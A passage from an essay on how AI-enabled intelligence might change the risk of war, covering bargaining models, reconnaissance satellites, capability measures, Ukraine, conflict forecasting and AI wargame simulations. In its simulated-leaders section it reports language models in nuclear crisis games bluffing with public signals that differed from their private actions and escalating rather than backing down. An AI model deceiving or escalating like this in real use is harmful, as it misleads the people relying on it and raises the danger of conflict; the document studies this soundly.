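But this offer, which would keep the whole gain from peace for A, also gives B the greatest possible reason to acquire private information about its own strength. B is indifferent between accepting 0.35 and fighting, so any news about its strength could change its decision. Half the time it would learn that it was stronger than average, and would then gain an average of 0.1 by fighting. The information is therefore worth 0.05 to B, which will want it if it costs less than that.

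If A knew that B had learned its own strength, A would raise its offer to 0.45, because all but the strongest quarter of B's possible types would accept that instead of fighting. This happens when learning is very cheap. When the cost is moderate, neither pattern is stable, because B would pay to learn if it expected an offer of 0.35 but not if it expected 0.45. B therefore learns some of the time, and A makes an offer in between.

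| Cost to B of learning its strength | How often B learns | A's offer to B | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Never | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 84% | 0.37 | 37% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.01 | Always | 0.45 | 25% |

The risk of war is highest, at nearly 40 percent, when the cost of learning is just under 0.05. B learns less often than it would at a lower cost, which by itself would make war less likely. But A also offers less, so more of the informed types refuse. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that in this kind of case the lower offer always raises the risk by more than the reduced learning lowers it.

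A less destructive war can also start in a different way. Suppose each side loses only 0.05 by fighting. A's best offer to an uninformed B is now 0.45, but its best offer to an informed B is only 0.35, because A loses so little in a war that it would rather make a low offer that only the weakest types accept and fight the rest. When the cost of learning is moderate, A sometimes makes the lower offer to an uninformed B, which refuses because it expects 0.45 from fighting. If B had investigated, it might have found that it was weak enough to accept. In this example, the risk of war is 75 percent when B always learns, and it peaks at about 78 percent when the cost of learning is slightly too high for B to always do so.

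AI could make it much cheaper for a government to assess its own forces, for instance by analysing training records or simulating battles. In the first example, a fall in the cost of learning from 0.06 to 0.04 raises the risk of war from zero to 37 percent, and a further fall to 0.01 lowers it only to 25 percent. The risk was zero when both sides were equally ignorant, and cheaper self-assessment never returns it to zero, because A cannot see what B learns. If A could see the results, it would offer each type of B enough to avoid a war.

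### Knowing what the dispute is worth

*Learning When to Fight* reaches a pessimistic conclusion about states that study themselves. The September 2026 paper *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* reaches a more hopeful one about a different kind of knowledge, namely what a state would gain by winning. An example is the value of a disputed strait after subtracting the losses and expense of taking and holding it.

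In this model, the two sides are in a confrontation that grows more dangerous as it continues. Instead of making offers, each decides how far to go before giving in. Peace holds if one side gives in before disaster strikes. That side then gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on prevailing. If disaster strikes first, both get 0.

Suppose prevailing could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each side, independently of what it is worth to the other. If neither side knows its own value, both act on the average of 5, and the probability of peace is 0.286. If each side learns its own value exactly, the probability rises to 0.533. When the possible values run only from 0 to 1, it rises less, from 0.800 to 0.873.

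When a state learns how much it stands to gain from a confrontation, it concedes sooner if the gain is small and holds out longer if the gain is large. But one concession ends the confrontation, so the side with less to gain has more influence on how long it lasts. If both sides' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the lower of the two averages only about 3.3. The paper proves that the overall effect of better information favours peace whenever the two sides start out alike and both learn more, even after accounting for the changes in strategy that this intuition leaves out.

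Better intelligence for only one side is less certain to lower the risk of war. If the two sides start out alike, a small improvement for one lowers the risk half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out different, an improvement for one can raise the risk. In the paper's example, one side knows its own value exactly, and the other knows little beyond the average. The poorly informed side gives in almost at once, so disaster is extremely unlikely. As that side becomes better informed, it holds out longer, and the probability of peace falls. A state that starts well behind its rival could therefore make a confrontation more dangerous by using AI to catch up, although the earlier peace depended on that state giving way.

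The model also gives a reason to doubt that technical measures to prevent accidents lower the overall risk of disaster. If better early warning lets a confrontation go further before disaster becomes likely, both sides in the model go further, and the probability of disaster before one side concedes stays the same. Such measures can still help in ways outside the model, for example by making a disaster less destructive.

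These results do not contradict those of Gibilisco and colleagues. In their model, only one state learns and its rival responds by changing an offer, whereas in the escalation model both sides can learn and no one makes offers. The escalation model also does not cover information about strength, which would change what both sides could expect from a fight. Its results support using AI to help governments judge whether a prize is worth having, which is proposed less often than using AI to count missiles.

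### Reconnaissance satellites and serious disputes

The models differ on whether better intelligence raises or lowers the risk of war, so the historical record matters. Reconnaissance satellites are probably the closest precedent for AI-enabled monitoring, since they gave a few states, and later many more, a regular view of other countries' forces.

*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle 2024) gives one reason to expect satellites to reduce fighting. In its model, two commanders each prepare one of two plans, and the combination of plans decides who would win. Each commander gets a report on the other's preparations and can withdraw and start again, so a battle happens only when both think they are well placed. If both sides' reports are no better than guesses, the chance of battle in each round is 25 percent. If both sides' reports are right 90 percent of the time, the chance falls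 to 9 percent, because the commander in the worse position usually sees this and withdraws. If only one side's reports improve, the chance stays at 25 percent. If one commander can force a battle, it is 50 percent however good the reports are. The model therefore suggests that observation prevents fighting best when it is mutual and neither side can force a battle.

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of states with and without reconnaissance satellites from 1950 to 2010. They counted militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, but only those with high casualties. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

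Satellites were associated with fewer serious disputes even when only one state had them, which is some evidence against the fear that one-sided gains usually lead to war. The result's statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how many wars satellites prevented. Serious disputes between any given pair of states are rare, so even a large proportional fall could mean only a few wars prevented.

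Early and Gartzke attribute the result to the openness of satellite reconnaissance. A spy's discovery usually has to stay secret, which makes it more useful for an attack than for bargaining. Satellites keep working even when everyone knows about them, so both states can account for the advantage they provide, and the weaker one can make concessions instead of fighting.

Early and Gartzke's other explanation, given in a summary for the Lowy Institute, is that a state with satellites can see a large attack coming, and that the attacker knows this. They use Pearl Harbor as an example of an attack that depended on surprise and would be harder to carry out today. A state that expects warning also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

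The study's implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. If satellites prevent wars mainly by exposing preparations for an attack, the study supports using AI to watch for troop movements, but it provides little evidence on whether AI that estimates who would win a war could help states reach a settlement. A count of serious disputes cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict fewer disputes.

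Satellite ownership could also be a sign of something else that keeps states out of wars. According to the Lowy Institute summary, the result holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries, but none of these is the same as having nuclear weapons. The first two states with reconnaissance satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had by far the largest nuclear arsenals, which gave them good reason to avoid a bloody war with each other whether or not they could photograph each other's bases. Wealth could also explain the result, since rich states can afford satellites and may have less to gain from conquest. Measures of national power reflect the size of an economy, but not necessarily how rich its people are. A comparison of non-nuclear states before and after they gained access to satellite images would be more convincing.

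The war in Ukraine challenges the argument about surprise. Gartzke and Early have written that satellites make aggression less useful by helping Ukrainian soldiers know where Russia is preparing to strike. Russia still attacked in February 2022, after commercial satellites had photographed its build-up for months and Western governments had warned of an invasion. The images showed where Russian forces were, but they could not correct Moscow's poor estimate of how well Ukraine would fight.

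### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Early American estimates of Soviet forces show what a large improvement in intelligence can change. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how little the United States knew at first. The most recent American maps of some Soviet regions dated from before the Russian Revolution, and a 1946 report on Soviet military power described any such report as educated guesswork at best.

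In 1956 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union already had about 100 modern M-4 long-range bombers, and many officials feared a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. U-2 spy planes then photographed the major Soviet bomber airfields, and the pictures showed no M-4s. But this better information did not settle the argument in Washington. The flights violated Soviet airspace, so President Eisenhower kept them secret even from members of Congress. Many members doubted figures whose source they could not see, and Congress kept defence spending high. An accurate estimate from an AI system could meet the same resistance if the people who had to act on it could not examine the evidence.

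After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the fear shifted to a "missile gap". In February 1960 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles able to reach the United States by 1961. That August, the American Corona programme recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. Analysts used Corona images to cut the estimate for 1961 to between 10 and 25. By 1962, according to Muszyński-Sulima, American agencies had found only six such missiles in the Soviet Union, fewer than the United States had.

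The mistake had been dangerous because some Americans argued for attacking before the Soviet Union grew too strong. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US strategic bomber force, urged the president to consider a first strike. Muszyński-Sulima argues that after Corona, the government no longer seriously considered such a war. Better intelligence could remove the reason for attacking early in this case because much of the shift in power that Americans feared was not happening. Information cannot solve a commitment problem when a rival really is about to become much stronger.

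The case also differs from the spy-report example, in which learning that a rival is weak leads a state to demand more. Muszyński-Sulima finds that the United States became less belligerent after learning that the Soviet Union was much weaker than it had feared, possibly because American leaders had been more worried about being attacked than interested in taking something from the Soviet Union. A government with territorial ambitions could become more belligerent after the same news.

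We should be careful about crediting satellites with keeping the peace. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union even when it believed it was falling behind, so Corona did not end a war. The Cuban missile crisis also took place in October 1962, after the missile gap had been disproved. Muszyński-Sulima, however, credits satellites with a calming effect during that crisis. Clouds hid Cuba from a satellite sent to photograph it, but images of Eastern Europe showed only minor military preparations. President Kennedy's advisers judged from these images that the Soviet Union was not getting ready for a major war.

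### Cannons after the fall of Constantinople

Satellites spread slowly among powerful states, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Tchaouchev (2025) uses a more sudden change in information in *Learning When to Fight*, a separate paper from the costly-learning model of the same title. In the early fifteenth century, European commanders disagreed about how useful cannons were. Gunsmiths had recently learned to make guns that could break through castle walls, but many soldiers still thought good walls were safe. In one treatise, Christine de Pizan called for 248 cannons to take a well-defended castle or city, roughly as many as the whole Kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

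In 1453 the Ottomans took Constantinople after a siege of 53 days. They used up to 70 cannons to fire more than 5,000 projectiles at land walls that no besieging army had breached in a thousand years. Their guns were no more advanced than those in Western Europe, but they used them in a new way. They fired several guns together at one point and kept up a nearly continuous bombardment, so the defenders could not repair the damage.

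Many Europeans saw the siege, and their accounts spread across the continent. News travelled slowly, so places closer to Constantinople got detailed reports sooner. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463 and assigned each to a Catholic diocese. Tchaouchev then estimated how early each diocese learned about the Ottoman tactics, based on the cost of transport from Constantinople, and compared the change in the number of sieges after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between places and of changes that affected all of them equally.

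Places one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about one fewer siege on average in the decade after the city fell in 1453. The effect was strongest at first and then faded, as we would expect if distant places eventually got the same news.

Sieges usually began with negotiations, so they resemble the bargaining in the basic example. Tchaouchev suggests that attackers and defenders now expected the same result from a bombardment. The defenders' private information also mattered less. An attacker might not know how much food a town had stored, but an extra month of food was of little use if the walls would fall in a day. After 1453, attackers used cannons more in negotiations. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the commander of the besieging army displayed his guns and threatened to execute a defender for each shot that damaged the walls.

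Fewer sieges did not necessarily mean a better outcome for the people inside the walls, since some surrendered because they now knew they would lose. In the bargaining model, this is how information prevents war. The case is also evidence against the view that weapons favouring the attacker always make war more common, because cannons made attack easier, yet sieges became less frequent once both sides understood this.

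The estimated effect seems large, given that Europe's 669 dioceses had 357 sieges over two decades, far fewer than one per diocese per decade. Much of the decline probably came from places where sieges were concentrated, such as northern Italy. That region was fairly close to Constantinople, and its main powers made peace at Lodi in 1454 after years of war. Tchaouchev uses historical evidence and placebo tests, which look for the effect where, under the theory, there should be none, to reject the explanation that Europeans stopped fighting one another to unite against the Ottomans. Even so, the Lodi peace could account for part of the pattern.

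If the result is right, a public demonstration reduced fighting because attackers and defenders could both learn from it. A secret estimate given to only one side would not have had the same effect. The study also suggests that new military technology tends to create disagreement before anyone has seen it used in war. AI could therefore help governments estimate the strength of familiar forces while making forces that rely on AI harder to judge.

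## How well can machines measure a rival's strength and resolve?

As Reed's model showed, an imperfect estimate of strength can still prevent war, but only if it is an estimate of the probability of victory. Machines are already good at counting weapons, but turning a count into a probability takes several more steps.

### From counting weapons to estimating who would win

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for the losses two forces inflict on each other. In the best-known version, a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. Suppose A has 1,000 tanks and B has 700. If the tanks and crews are equally good, A's strength is 1,000,000 and B's is 490,000, and A wins with about 714 tanks left. But B wins if each of its tanks is more than 2.04 times as effective as each of A's.

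Suppose A's analysts have counted every tank correctly, but know only that B's tanks are between one and three times as effective as A's, with every value equally likely. A then has a 52 percent chance of winning, so even with a perfect count, its analysts can predict the winner only slightly better than chance.

The equations for predicting who will win a war are doubtful. According to a summary by the Dupuy Institute, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that several methods are plausible but nobody has shown with evidence that any of them works. He found no empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces. Predictions based on how armies use their weapons have also had a poor record.

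Political scientists who need to measure the strength of thousands of pairs of countries usually take a simpler approach. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes the standard measure, the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total in six categories. The example below uses invented figures for two countries.

| Share of the world total | A | B |
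|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 6% | 2% |
| Military personnel | 4% | 2% |
| Iron and steel production | 1% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 2% | 6% |
| Population | 1% | 6% |
| Urban population | 1% | 6% |
| Average | 2.5% | 5% |

The capability ratio is A's average divided by the sum of both averages, here 2.5 / 7.5, or one third. On this measure B is twice as powerful as A, although A has twice as many soldiers and spends three times as much on them. B's industry might decide a long war, but A could well win a short one. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it gives steel and soldiers the same weight in every dispute.

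Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes and found it barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. They entered the six components separately, rather than averaging them in advance, and let an algorithm learn from past disputes which combinations went with victory. The algorithm was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those that do well on cases held back from training. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score estimates the probability that A would win if it fought B, which is the p of the bargaining model. The capability ratio was never designed to measure that probability.

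The new score was an order of magnitude better than the ratio at predicting outcomes, but the ratio was a very poor predictor. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the error left by guessing, for example, a measure ten times better would remove 20 percent and leave 80 percent. Still, Carroll and Kenkel achieved this improvement without collecting new intelligence. Averaging the old numbers had discarded much of the information they contained about strength.

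When Carroll and Kenkel used the better measure to repeat a study by Reed and colleagues, they found, contrary to the original conclusions, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has most of the power. The bargaining model predicts this, because such a state has much less than it could win by fighting. In 18 other studies, replacing the old ratio with the new measure usually improved the fit to the data.

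The same method may work less well for a government in a crisis. Most disputes in such records stop well short of war, so an algorithm trained on them partly learns to predict who backs down, which depends on resolve as well as strength. States also tend to settle when both can see who would win, which leaves fewer one-sided contests in the record. And an algorithm trained on battles with older weapons may be wrong about new ones.

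Estimating how well each country turns its resources into military results gets closer to measuring its fighting power. According to PoliSciData, a 2025 study by Kenkel and Ramsay does this with a model of both bargaining and fighting. They use how past disputes escalated and ended to estimate each country's "force multiplier" and, separately, how much its leaders would suffer at home for backing down. The second estimate is close to a measure of resolve. But a force multiplier estimated from past disputes is a poor guide to an army that has changed since its last dispute, as Japan's had by 1904.

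### What current systems can see

Systems like Maven can search far more pictures for military equipment than human analysts could examine. Private companies can now do some of this too, by combining satellite images with signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Most airliners and many military aircraft transmit their position through a system called ADS-B, and large merchant ships use a similar one called AIS. Both exist to prevent collisions, and anyone with a receiver can collect the data.

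The Chinese firm MizarVision used such sources to follow American forces in 2026. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company claims on its website that it quickly located weapons and equipment in the Middle East as tension with Iran rose, and worked out how US carrier groups refuelled. The company also says it followed the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that it can track the transport of US medium-range missiles in Asia in real time.

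These are a company's claims about its own product, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the company names neither its clients nor its data sources. If even some of the claims are right, a private firm now provides surveillance that only the richest states could once afford. The refuelling claim is the most relevant to judging strength, because a navy's supply routine limits how long and where it can fight. An analyst can therefore learn more from patterns in movement than from a count of ships.

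Machines can't directly measure how good the crews are, what the commander plans to do, or whether the soldiers would keep fighting after heavy losses. Analysts can sometimes estimate such things indirectly, for instance by using the frequency of exercises as a proxy for skill. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns about relying on such proxies. Military spending is a common one, but it measures what goes into an army, and cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption all raise it without adding to fighting power. When Nigeria revised its economic statistics in 2014, its recorded GDP rose by 89 percent, and many formulas for national power would have rated the country almost twice as powerful.

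A proxy can also change behaviour once people start acting on it. Kitchen cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who used counts of enemy dead to judge progress in the Vietnam War. Kitchen accepts that statistics can describe particular capabilities accurately, but he objects to combining them into a single score or dashboard, because the weights are arbitrary and the neat result gives policymakers false confidence. Different kinds of power cannot simply be added up, because a state can rarely convert one into another when it needs to.

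This criticism applies less strongly to a learned score like Carroll and Kenkel's, whose weights are fitted to predict outcomes, but it still applies to their data. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that conflict researchers tend to leave out factors such as national morale because they are hard to measure. No algorithm can recover the effect of morale from six numbers that don't include it, except where morale correlates with one of them.

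### The misjudgement of 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine is a hard test for these methods. American officials correctly forecast that Russia would attack, but many experts were badly wrong about what would happen next. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, the foreign policy specialist Robert Kagan published an article in the Washington Post that skipped the war itself and described the map of Europe after a Russian conquest, with Ukraine no longer an independent state. *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"* (2026), a Weekly Sift essay on a book about such errors, calls this a typical expert view at the time. Within six weeks of the invasion, Russian forces had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

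The standard measures would probably not have done better. Russia was ahead of Ukraine on all six components of the capability index, usually by a wide margin. Any score built from those components would very probably have favoured Russia, whether a researcher or an algorithm chose the weights.

Some of what the experts missed already existed in February 2022. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study published by the US Marine Corps University, argues from three cases, including Ukraine, that military analysis of readiness, the ability to project power and foreign intervention explains the course of a war better than abstract measures of power do. An army's readiness leaves traces in maintenance records, intercepted conversations and pictures of badly kept vehicles. There is usually too much of this material for human analysts to review, so AI seems most likely to improve estimates of strength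 here.

Other things the experts missed did not yet exist. According to The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*, Ukraine had almost no drone production when the war began, and by 2024 it was making millions of drones. Russia, which at one point had to import drones from Iran, also greatly expanded its production. Satellites could not have photographed those factories in 2022, so a machine would have had to predict how fast Ukrainian engineers would adapt, how much foreign governments would give, and how Russia would respond to both. The longer a war lasts, the more its result depends on developments like these, and the less a prewar count of forces helps to predict it.

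The war in Ukraine supports Fearon's suspicion that honest mistakes cause more disagreement about strength than secrets do. Many Western experts underestimated Ukraine much as the Kremlin did, even though they had different information and no reason to share its optimism.

It would be hard to tell whether a new method of estimating strength was better. Kitchen describes power as a probability and warns against judging it by the result of a single contest. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam because it failed to achieve its aims there. Similarly, an analyst who gave Russia an 80 percent chance of a quick victory was not necessarily wrong. We would need to look at many wars in which the analyst said 80 percent and check whether the favourite won about four fifths of them. Wars between states are too rare for that, especially wars fought with current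 weapons. A government could therefore have an excellent estimating system but no good way to prove its quality to itself or to a rival.

### Counting AI

Armies increasingly depend on AI, which is even harder to measure than other parts of their strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They also describe existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, citing research on flaws in the tests developers use.

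Satellite images can help show a data centre's capacity, but the building looks the same after its owner loads a much better model onto the same chips. The owner can also copy that model to other sites within hours, whereas a second squadron of aircraft takes years to build. Tests of publicly available models don't help much in assessing a secret military system. Even a government that obtained a copy of the system would have to guess how well the rival's officers use it.

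Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides might go to war with each thinking it has a good chance of winning. They add that one side may have secretly broken into the other's computer networks, a problem with no close equivalent for tanks. The victim would then enter a confrontation wrong about its own strength because it doesn't know its systems are compromised. Better intelligence about the rival's equipment would not reveal the problem unless it also exposed the intrusion.

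Advanced AI could provide information, help monitor arms control agreements and reduce some errors caused by human emotion and limited attention. Its net effect probably depends on whether weapons that rely on AI change faster than the methods for assessing them. If they do, uncertainty about strength will grow even while analysts get better at assessing everything else.

### Reading resolve

A rival's resolve is how much its leaders would put up with, and they may not know that themselves until they have to choose. Analysts usually start from what is at stake. *Revenge of the Experts*, an article from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, recommends looking at the documented record of what each side has done instead of guessing what anyone privately believes. It puts the probability of conflict at about 70 percent in the gravest crises, such as those that one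 side sees as existential, and about 37 percent in less serious ones. A machine could classify crises this way from public sources. The difference is useful, but by that estimate nearly a third of the gravest crises still end without conflict, and the classification does not show which ones.

Katagiri and Min (2019), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical learning to study how governments judge resolve from words and actions. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave West Berlin. The documents included public statements, private statements and the White House's evaluations of Soviet resolve. They then compared how much each kind of signal changed those evaluations.

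Material actions influenced the White House more than public or private statements did, which fits Fearon's account of costly signals. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which fits it less well, because a leader who breaks a public promise has more to lose at home. Katagiri and Min attribute this difference to noise, since policymakers receive so many public statements that it is hard to pick out the ones that matter.

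If noise is the main problem, AI could help a great deal, since a machine can read every speech and compare it with every earlier one. But the study measured only what the White House thought about Soviet resolve, so it doesn't show how often the White House was right. To train a machine to recognise resolve, researchers would need many cases in which they know what the leaders on the other side were really prepared to do. Archives sometimes reveal this decades later, but a leader who gave way may have destroyed the relevant papers or never written them.

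### Simulated leaders

The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that let its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Such a tool can help an analyst consider a response that she had overlooked. Estimating resolve with it is harder, because the simulated leader would have to back down at about the same point as the real one.

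*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how language models behave in this role. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

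Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. Payne also added accidents, in which the programme replaced a chosen action with a more dangerous one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

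The models often signalled one thing and did another, and reasoned in writing about how the opponent would interpret this, which makes them resemble the bluffing states of the bargaining model. Unlike most real leaders, though, they responded to threats with counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Real crises often end with one side giving way, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962.

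An analyst who used such a simulation to predict a real rival would overestimate its resolve. In the basic example, that error only leaves A with a worse bargain. It becomes dangerous if A concludes that the rival will fight no matter what A offers, because A may then see no point in negotiating and prefer to attack first.

A small change to the scenario, adding a deadline, also made the models behave very differently. Claude won all of its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a time limit but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the exact percentages are imprecise. But the size of the reversal suggests that an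 analyst using a model to simulate a foreign president could get a cautious or a reckless one, depending on whether she mentioned a deadline.

Payne also reports that conflict escalated faster when both sides' signals were highly credible. In the bargaining model, credible signals help states find a deal that both prefer to war. The simulated leaders apparently learned that the opponent meant its threats and responded by preparing for the worst. This is weak evidence about human behaviour, but it shows that accurate information about an opponent's resolve helps only if the decision-maker who receives it is willing to settle.

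Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Their behaviour also changed little when the opponent's characteristics changed, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to distinguish one leader from another. Payne concludes that simulation can be a powerful aid to strategic analysis, but only after researchers have calibrated it against known patterns of human reasoning.

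Neither study tests whether a simulated leader can predict a real one. Payne's leaders are fictional, and Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts playing a game. A proper test would record a simulated leader's choices before a real crisis and compare them with what the real leader then did, over enough crises to rule out luck. It should also check whether the simulation beats a simple rule, such as predicting that the leader will do what he did last time. Newer models may well pass such a test, but better reasoning alone would not show that they can predict a leader, because a model could play a crisis well and still poorly imitate an anxious president who has misunderstood his generals.

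### A false report about a Chinese ship

An estimate affects war only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and errors can enter on the way. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes a case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces began planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

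*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), The Straits Times' summary of CNN's account, says officials called off a US operation to board a Chinese ship after finding that an analyst had used an AI chatbot and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

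Boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to war, and that phrase is one person's judgement. The check also worked, because somebody questioned the report in time. The mistake is still worrying because machines are supposed to be good at identifying physical things like cargo, which requires no insight into a leader's mind.

Mistakes like this are especially likely when analysts search for something rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a system classifies 99 percent of all ships correctly. If it examines 10,000 ships, it will probably flag the one that matters along with about 100 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A commander who hears that the system is 99 percent accurate could easily conclude that each alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. CNN's account does not suggest that the analyst was screening ships in bulk, but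 anyone who asks a chatbot about enough suspicious cargoes will have the same problem with false alarms.

People also seem to have trusted the report more as it was passed along. An analyst who has just used a chatbot knows how tentative the answer is, but an officer who receives the finished report sees only the conclusion, unless the report describes how the analyst reached it. An officer who thinks a ship may soon be out of reach also has little time to ask about the analyst's method.

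Correct information can also fail to reach the people making decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers the investigation into an American missile strike in late February 2026 that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. Citing the Los Angeles Times, it reports that an intelligence analyst had written a note identifying the target as a school, but the people choosing targets missed it, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

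### Agencies with aims of their own

In both of those cases people made honest mistakes. In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a preliminary draft, Davis (2021) considers what happens when an intelligence agency has accurate information and a reason to withhold it. Leaders depend on agencies for information, but the bargaining model leaves this out by treating a state as one person who knows its own strength. An agency may care more about winning a war, or less about its costs, than the leader does.

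Davis makes the point with an intentionally extreme case. B knows everything. A's leader knows everything except how strong A is, which A's intelligence agency has discovered. A's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total capabilities. Suppose B's capabilities are 1, and A's are equally likely to be 3 (high), 1 (medium) or 0 (low). War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| A's true strength | A's chance of winning | Most that B will let A have | What the agency reports |
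|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.75 | 0.85 | High |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.60 | High |
| Low | 0 | 0.10 | Low |

The agency in this example values victory 1.5 times as much as the leader does. When A is weak, the agency reports honestly to avoid a hopeless war. When A's strength is medium, an honest report would lead to a settlement worth 0.60. A war would be worth 0.65 to the agency (0.5 × 1.5, less 0.1), so it reports that A's strength is high and hopes the leader will demand too much.

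The leader knows that a report of high strength could mean either high or medium. A demand of 0.60 would be safe. A demand of 0.85 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.625. The leader therefore makes the larger demand, and the two states go to war whenever A's strength is medium, which is one time in three. If the agency valued victory no more than the leader did, it would report honestly and there would be no war. In this example, it would still report honestly if it valued victory up to 1.4 times as much as the leader did.

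Davis acknowledges that a rival would rarely know a state's strength better than the state's own leader, but says the same problem can distort what a leader learns about other countries. Better satellites and algorithms don't solve this problem, because the agency in the model already has perfect information. If the leader distrusts the agency, it may be sensible to pay less attention to its reports, however accurate they are. Davis speculates that this could partly explain why Donald Trump disregarded intelligence briefings in his first term, when many of his senior advisers disagreed with his foreign policy.

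AI might help by letting leaders check what they are told. The result depends on the agency being able to report "high" strength without showing evidence. If the leader's own staff could use AI to trace that claim to training records and exercise results, the agency would find it harder to pass off an army of medium strength as a strong one. This would work only if the agency did not control which records the system could read. But intelligence and defence agencies are likely to build these systems, choose their data and decide who may use them.

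A system can also have an unintended bias, for example because its developers trained it on years of optimistic assessments by the army it is now assessing. In one respect this is worse than Davis's agency, because the leader does not know to allow for the bias. Suppose medium strength is twice as likely as high strength. A leader who knows that reports of high strength are unreliable does better with the safe demand of 0.60, which avoids war. A leader who believes the same report because it came from a machine demands 0.85 and goes to war two times out of three.

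## How well can machines forecast wars, and what does a forecast change?

A government may want to know whether a war is coming even if it cannot tell who would win. Conflict forecasters look for patterns in past fighting, usually without working out what either side would gain from a war. A reliable warning could give governments time to negotiate, or to prepare so well that an attack no longer looked worthwhile.

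### How VIEWS makes its forecasts

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System. It estimates how many people will die in armed conflict each month in each country and, for Africa and the Middle East, in each roughly 55-kilometre-wide grid square. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival model against VIEWS, reports that these local forecasts reach up to 36 months ahead.

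The main VIEWS forecasts cover deaths in fighting that involves at least one government. Most such conflicts are civil wars, so their record is only indirect evidence about forecasting wars between states.

In 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to a forecasting contest, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024). Contestants received about 100 kinds of data for each country or grid square. They had to use data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year.

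*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry. The system uses data on past fighting, geography, natural resources, population, climate and, to some extent, the economy. To forecast December 2018 from data ending 14 months earlier, in October 2017, it learns from past months whose outcomes 14 months later are already known. It first estimates the chance that anyone will die in fighting in a grid square, and then how many would die if anyone did. The two steps are useful because fewer than 0.4 percent of squares have any such deaths in an average month.

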